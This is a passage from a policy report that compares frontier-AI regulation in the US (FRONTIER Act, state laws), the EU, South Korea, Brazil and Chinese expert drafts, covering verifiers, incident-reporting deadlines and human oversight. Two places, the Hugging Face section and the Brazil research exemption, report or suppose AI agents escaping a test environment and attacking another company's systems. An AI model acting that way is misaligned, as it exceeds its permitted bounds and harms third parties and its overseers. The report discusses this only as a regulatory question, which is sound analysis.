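Neither US bill has an equivalent to ethics review. The closest provision is the FRONTIER Act's standard for acceptable safety, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is much narrower than an ethics review. For example, a companion chatbot that made lonely people dependent on it would raise no issue under the Act unless it could also contribute to a catastrophe.

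### Outside audits instead of permits

The FRONTIER Act requires two kinds of outside check. A large developer's yearly audit checks whether the company has followed its own framework. For very large developers, a licensed verifier also judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. If a company set its danger threshold so high that no model could cross it, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied, but a verifier should object to the threshold.

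Verification would work as follows:

1. The Under Secretary licenses an organisation after examining its methods, its staff and its independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer hires the organisation and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
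4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether this is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier therefore has the duty to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer must report incidents but has no separate duty to give this warning, and smaller developers wouldn't have a verifier to give it for them.

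Unlike the Model Law's permits, this system wouldn't delay work, and the verifier could examine a finished model instead of plans. Because the verifier reports directly to the government, the company couldn't hide a bad result.

The main weakness is that a developer can release a model without waiting for a favourable report. It could, for example, publish the weights in January and receive a damning assessment in June. The emergency power might prevent such a release, but only if somebody recognised the danger in time.

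The developer also chooses and pays its verifier, which might go easy on a client it doesn't want to lose. With only a few very large developers, a verifier might depend on one client for most of its income. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. This should make verifiers more careful, but the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

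Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the December panel, said his state was struggling with the same conflict of interest. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Schruers's point holds for the FRONTIER Act, whose safety standard requires a verifier to weigh, for example, a small chance of a pandemic against the value of faster medical research. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

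There may also be too few verifiers. The duty to hire one would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation able to do the work, so it would never start if no qualified organisation applied.

Outside verification would probably detect dangerous models better than the Model Law's permit, but a permit would be better at preventing an irreversible release. China could combine them by requiring a favourable report from a licensed verifier before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, while allowing other work without one. The Scholars' Draft already lets companies hire outside assessors, so it would need to add a licensing system and a duty to send the report to the regulator.

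### State laws already passed

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

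The California and New York laws do not require outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 does, and this is its main difference from those laws, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The Illinois legislature passed the bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June federal draft, which expanded on the idea.

The FRONTIER Act could undo much of this state regulation. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. All three state laws deal with at least one of these, although a state might argue that an obligation already in force isn't "new". States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as those on privacy and fraud.

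The sponsors wanted one national standard, but Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published by the end of that month. The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one. It would be harder to rank a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

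Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experience can guide Congress, and Zhi Zhenfeng takes the same view of local legislation in China. The FRONTIER Act gives this view some support, since its audits build on the Illinois bill. But Schruers objects that companies would meanwhile have to follow several sets of rules.

### Reporting the Hugging Face break-in

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to think its agents were responsible, because the bill's loss-of-control category has no exception for tests. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have required a report, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". SB 53 probably didn't require one either, because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The RAISE Act didn't require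 one because it wasn't yet in force, and SB 315 probably didn't because the legislature had passed it only weeks earlier.

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the break-in, even though Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to it. His side could argue that the incident wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and its duties apply to systems that a company offers to others, whereas the break-in involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

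Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Yet the bill would keep incident reports confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, but Congress would get only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting by January 2028. The bill would not have given Hugging Face the right to learn whose agents had attacked it.

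## Comparison with the European Union, South Korea and Brazil

The European Union and South Korea have AI statutes in force that place duties on developers of the most capable models. Brazil's bill has passed the Senate but not the Chamber of Deputies. The EU's rules are the most detailed of the three. They can apply to Chinese companies, because the AI Act of 2024 covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based.

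### EU duties for models with systemic risk

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, and another for "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. Providers of these models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue against the presumption, and the European Commission can also apply the extra duties to models below the threshold.

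Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

The Act leaves the details to the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts prepared. Zhang and colleagues explain that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while other companies must show it another way. CSET calls the Code's chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

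That chapter singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before a company puts a model on the market, it needs a framework that sorts these risks into tiers by what the model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the company must estimate when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier. The company also sets trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, for lighter evaluations along the way.

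Signatories must then send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, before the model goes on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. This requirement is weaker than the permit in China's Model Law because the company doesn't have to wait for approval. But the AI Office receives evidence about an existing model, whereas the Model Law's regulator would have to judge a plan.

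The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two earlier Chinese drafts each set two limits on fines but do not specify which applies.

The EU is less demanding on human intervention. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require a stop function. A company that signs the Code of Practice has to assess whether people could lose the ability to direct its model or shut it down, but it decides for itself how to respond to the findings. EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's human oversight rules, which apply to high-risk uses.

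### The Code's incident deadlines

How long a signatory has to report depends on the harm:

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- **Ten days:** a death
- **15 days:** serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

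A company has longer to report a death than a stolen model. The likely reason is that an attack or outage can still be spreading, so an early warning may help others, while it can take some time to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

The period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident and has reason to suspect its model. To prevent companies from delaying this start by not looking for incidents, the Code requires signatories to search the press, research papers and incident databases, and to give users, outsiders and the companies that build on a model a clear way to report problems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises these rules.

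The Code's requirements for the contents of a report are also better suited to AI than the Model Law's. A signatory must explain the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the root cause and the corrections it has made. It must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. Neither of the earlier Chinese drafts requires a final report. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly less afraid to report.

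Even the EU rules have gaps. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same event counts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found no duty to report near misses in the EU rules. The rules also don't let officials combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

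### South Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act, often translated as the AI Basic Act, took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide. The Act classifies AI as "high-performance" based mainly on the computing power used in training, and as "high-impact" based mainly on what it is used for. A system can belong to both categories and have both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

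South Korea's threshold for high-performance AI is 10²⁶ operations in total. (Stimson Center gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) makes clear that the figure is cumulative.) DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. A company with a model above the threshold could therefore still argue that it isn't risky enough to count.

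Article 32 of South Korea's Framework Act contains the safety duties for high-performance AI. The draft decree of September 2025 required operators to identify, assess and reduce risks and to plan for emergencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Cooley describes a risk management plan and user protection measures covering the system's whole life, with the results sent to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This resembles the yearly report on critical AI in the Scholars' Draft, except that a Korean company can check one of the tests for itself.

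The ministry is still working out what these duties mean in practice. It published drafts of two notices and five guidelines in September 2025, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), and a draft notification on high-performance AI was under consultation in 2026. The notification matters because the Act and decree require developers to assess risks without defining an acceptable result. Article 32 also sets no deadline for reporting incidents, and adding one by notification would be easier than amending the Act.

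The Act requires human oversight only for high-impact AI. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes this oversight as continuous human supervision, alongside duties to explain decisions, protect users and keep records. The requirement would not cover a very capable model that nobody uses for hiring, medicine or another sensitive purpose. The Act also allows, but doesn't require, organisations to set up their own AI ethics committees. China's official ethics rules are much stricter on this point.

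South Korea's fines are light. The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct a problem or suspend a service. Chambers and Partners explains that a company breaking the rules on high-impact AI can be fined only if it ignores such an order, and the fine is capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry also promised at least a year of guidance before it imposes any fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. For a frontier developer, suspension is a far more serious threat than the fine.

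### Brazil's Bill 2338/2023

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has been examining it since March 2025. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the Chamber's version, had expected to deliver it by the end of 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, later set the vote for 9 June 2026, but that day he postponed it to seek agreement with the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026).

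On 5 November the Chamber's record still showed no opinion from Ribeiro and no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). Any change the Chamber makes will send the bill back to the Senate. Even if the bill passed unchanged, most of it would take effect only 730 days after publication.

The Brazilian Senate's text (National Congress of Brazil, 2024) classifies AI as high-risk mainly by use. Its list includes medical diagnosis, hiring, self-driving vehicles and safety devices in power and water networks. Regulators can add uses to the list, and one criterion for doing so is whether the damage could be reversed. The Chinese drafts would be better if they included that criterion.

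Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its developer or the organisation deploying it must assess its effects on fundamental rights and plan how to prevent or reverse harm. The developer must share the assessment with the authority for its sector. For most other companies, a simpler preliminary assessment of their system's risk is optional. The Brazilian Senate committee changed this preliminary assessment from a duty to a good practice, according to its minutes (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). It remained compulsory for generative and general-purpose AI, according to DataGuidance.

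Developers of general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk have further duties under Article 30, including providing technical documentation that companies further down the supply chain can understand. The bill defines systemic risk by its effect on fundamental rights and sets no computing power threshold.

Article 8 is more specific about human supervision than anything in the Chinese drafts. The people who supervise a high-risk system must be able to understand and interpret it, make decisions and intervene, and they must give priority to irreversible effects. But the developer or deployer can use effective alternatives instead if it shows that human supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If regulators classed the agent that sends 500 payments a minute as high-risk, its provider could argue that nobody can supervise it by hand and offer a spending limit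 instead. The limit might well protect customers better than an employee clicking to approve payments.

People affected by a high-risk system can also ask for a human review. Unlike the Scholars' Draft, the bill doesn't limit this right to decisions made by AI alone, so an organization couldn't avoid a review just by having an employee approve the AI's decision.

The bill has two rules on incidents. Article 42 covers reports of serious incidents, and Article 25 requires a company to immediately tell the sector's authority and the other companies in the chain if it discovers an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights after launch. Because a risk is enough to trigger this duty, Article 25 could cover some near misses, but it would not cover a model still in the laboratory.

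Brazil's treatment of research is worth copying. The bill exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but tests "under real conditions" must comply. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line, while the Scholars' Draft has no such limit on its research exemption. If an agent escaped its test environment and attacked another company's network, a regulator in Brazil or the EU could argue that the test was taking place under real conditions. That argument might fail because the developer never intended to test outside the laboratory, but it would be harder to make under the Scholars' Draft.

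### The texts side by side

"Absent" in the table refers to the provisions named, and other laws may impose the duty.

| Text | Legal status | Threshold | Assessment | Human intervention | Incident deadline | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code voluntary | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluation and risk assessment; report to the AI Office before release | Absent from Article 55; oversight rules for high-risk uses postponed | 2 to 15 days under the Code; "without undue delay" under the Act | Absent from Article 55 |
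| South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force | 10²⁶ operations, plus tests of technology and risk | Risk assessment and management, with results to the ministry | High-impact AI only | Absent from Article 32 | Voluntary committees |
| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate; before the Chamber | List of high-risk uses; systemic risk without a figure | Impact assessment for high-risk AI; preliminary assessment for general-purpose AI | Supervision of high-risk AI, and human review | "Immediately" for unexpected risks; serious incidents under Article 42 | Absent from the duties for high-risk AI |
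| Model Law 1.0 | Expert draft | Negative list, no figures | Before launch and during use; permit for listed AI | Takeover of listed products at any time | No fixed deadline | Required, with details left to national regulations |
| Scholars' Draft | Expert draft | Critical AI, no figures | Before launch; yearly for critical AI | Effective supervision of critical AI, and human review | "Promptly" | Absent; companies check compliance with other rules |
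| Zhejiang Draft | Expert draft | Not known | Whether a system suits its task, repeated after changes | Would grade the conditions for takeover; any duty not known | Not known | Not known |

### Binding law and proposals

The EU and Korean statutes bind developers, but the Chinese drafts and Brazil's bill currently do not. However, if China's legislature adopted either of the earlier drafts unchanged, the revenue-based fines could cost a large company far more than Korea's fines can.

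The EU's penalties are large enough to worry any company, but the Commission has to be willing to impose them. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, doubts that it is. He argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that the United States treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it is too early to say whether he is right.

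Views also differ on whether EU law will change how companies build models for other markets. On one view, reported by Schwab and colleagues, a developer can train a single model, give European customers full documentation and offer the minimum elsewhere. This was harder under EU privacy law, because companies had to rebuild their data-processing systems to comply. The opposing view is that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

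Both can be true of different duties. A Shenzhen company could send its risk report to Brussels without ever showing it to a Chinese regulator. But if it complied with the Code by training its model to refuse help with pathogens, it would have little reason to remove that training for customers in China. EU law may therefore improve the safety of Chinese models more than it improves Chinese officials' knowledge of them.

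### Fixed numbers and official discretion

The EU's threshold is one-tenth of Korea's, which is the same as the threshold in the United States' FRONTIER Act. According to estimates ChinaTalk cited, the largest Chinese training runs would be above the EU threshold but well below Korea's.

The EU is best prepared for more efficient training, which could bring dangerous models below any fixed compute threshold. Models above the EU's threshold are only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can still add a smaller model to that category if it turns out to be dangerous.

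Brazil may give regulators more discretion. Ribeiro plans to remove the Senate's risk classes and let regulators decide what counts as high-risk, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. He argues that a technology may be risky when it is new but much less so after people have tested and controlled it. On 11 November he again called for flexible rules that allow frequent updates, and cited AI executives' fears of losing control, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

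That would make the Brazilian bill more like the Model Law, with the same uncertainty for companies. Ribeiro is right that a list of risky technologies will go out of date, but the legislature could put a starting number or list in the statute and let regulators revise it, so companies could plan around it from the first day.

### Purpose-built and borrowed reporting channels

The EU built a reporting channel for AI models. Providers report to the AI Office using a form with questions about the model. Most other governments reuse channels they created for something else, such as data breaches, network failures or faulty medical devices. China, for example, uses the channel set up by its cybersecurity reporting rules.

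Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI as of 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found that reporting duties mostly use channels inherited from older regimes. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues are still revising the data in this working paper, but the pattern is strong enough that small corrections shouldn't change it.

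It can be sensible to borrow an existing reporting channel, because the regulator already has staff, a reporting form and a telephone number, and companies know how to use them. But the channel also keeps the old regime's rules on who should report. Banks report to the bank regulator and hospitals to the health regulator. If a language model gives dangerous advice in both a bank and a hospital, each regulator receives a report from a customer that can't explain the model's behaviour, and the developer may not have to report to anyone. Schwab and colleagues repeatedly found that duties fall on the companies that deploy or buy AI, because the older rules already covered them.

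Brazil's bill would partly solve this problem. Both developers and deployers would have to report unexpected risks and warn each other. But reports would go to the authority for the relevant sector, so the developer of a general-purpose model might have to contact several authorities, much as it would under the Scholars' Draft. The bill provides for a central authority to coordinate them.

A dedicated reporting channel also has drawbacks. A European company whose model weights are stolen may have to file separate reports with the AI Office and a cybersecurity authority, with different forms and deadlines. The new office must also employ people who can tell a serious failure from a trivial one. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on their own findings, so a government could set up a good channel and still be unable to act on the reports.

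China could combine the two approaches without waiting for a comprehensive law. The internet regulator already receives incident reports within hours. It could keep that channel, extend the reporting duty to developers, and add a short list of AI failures and near misses to the incidents that must be reported. The final report that the cybersecurity rules already require could include the Code's questions about the model's role and the root cause.
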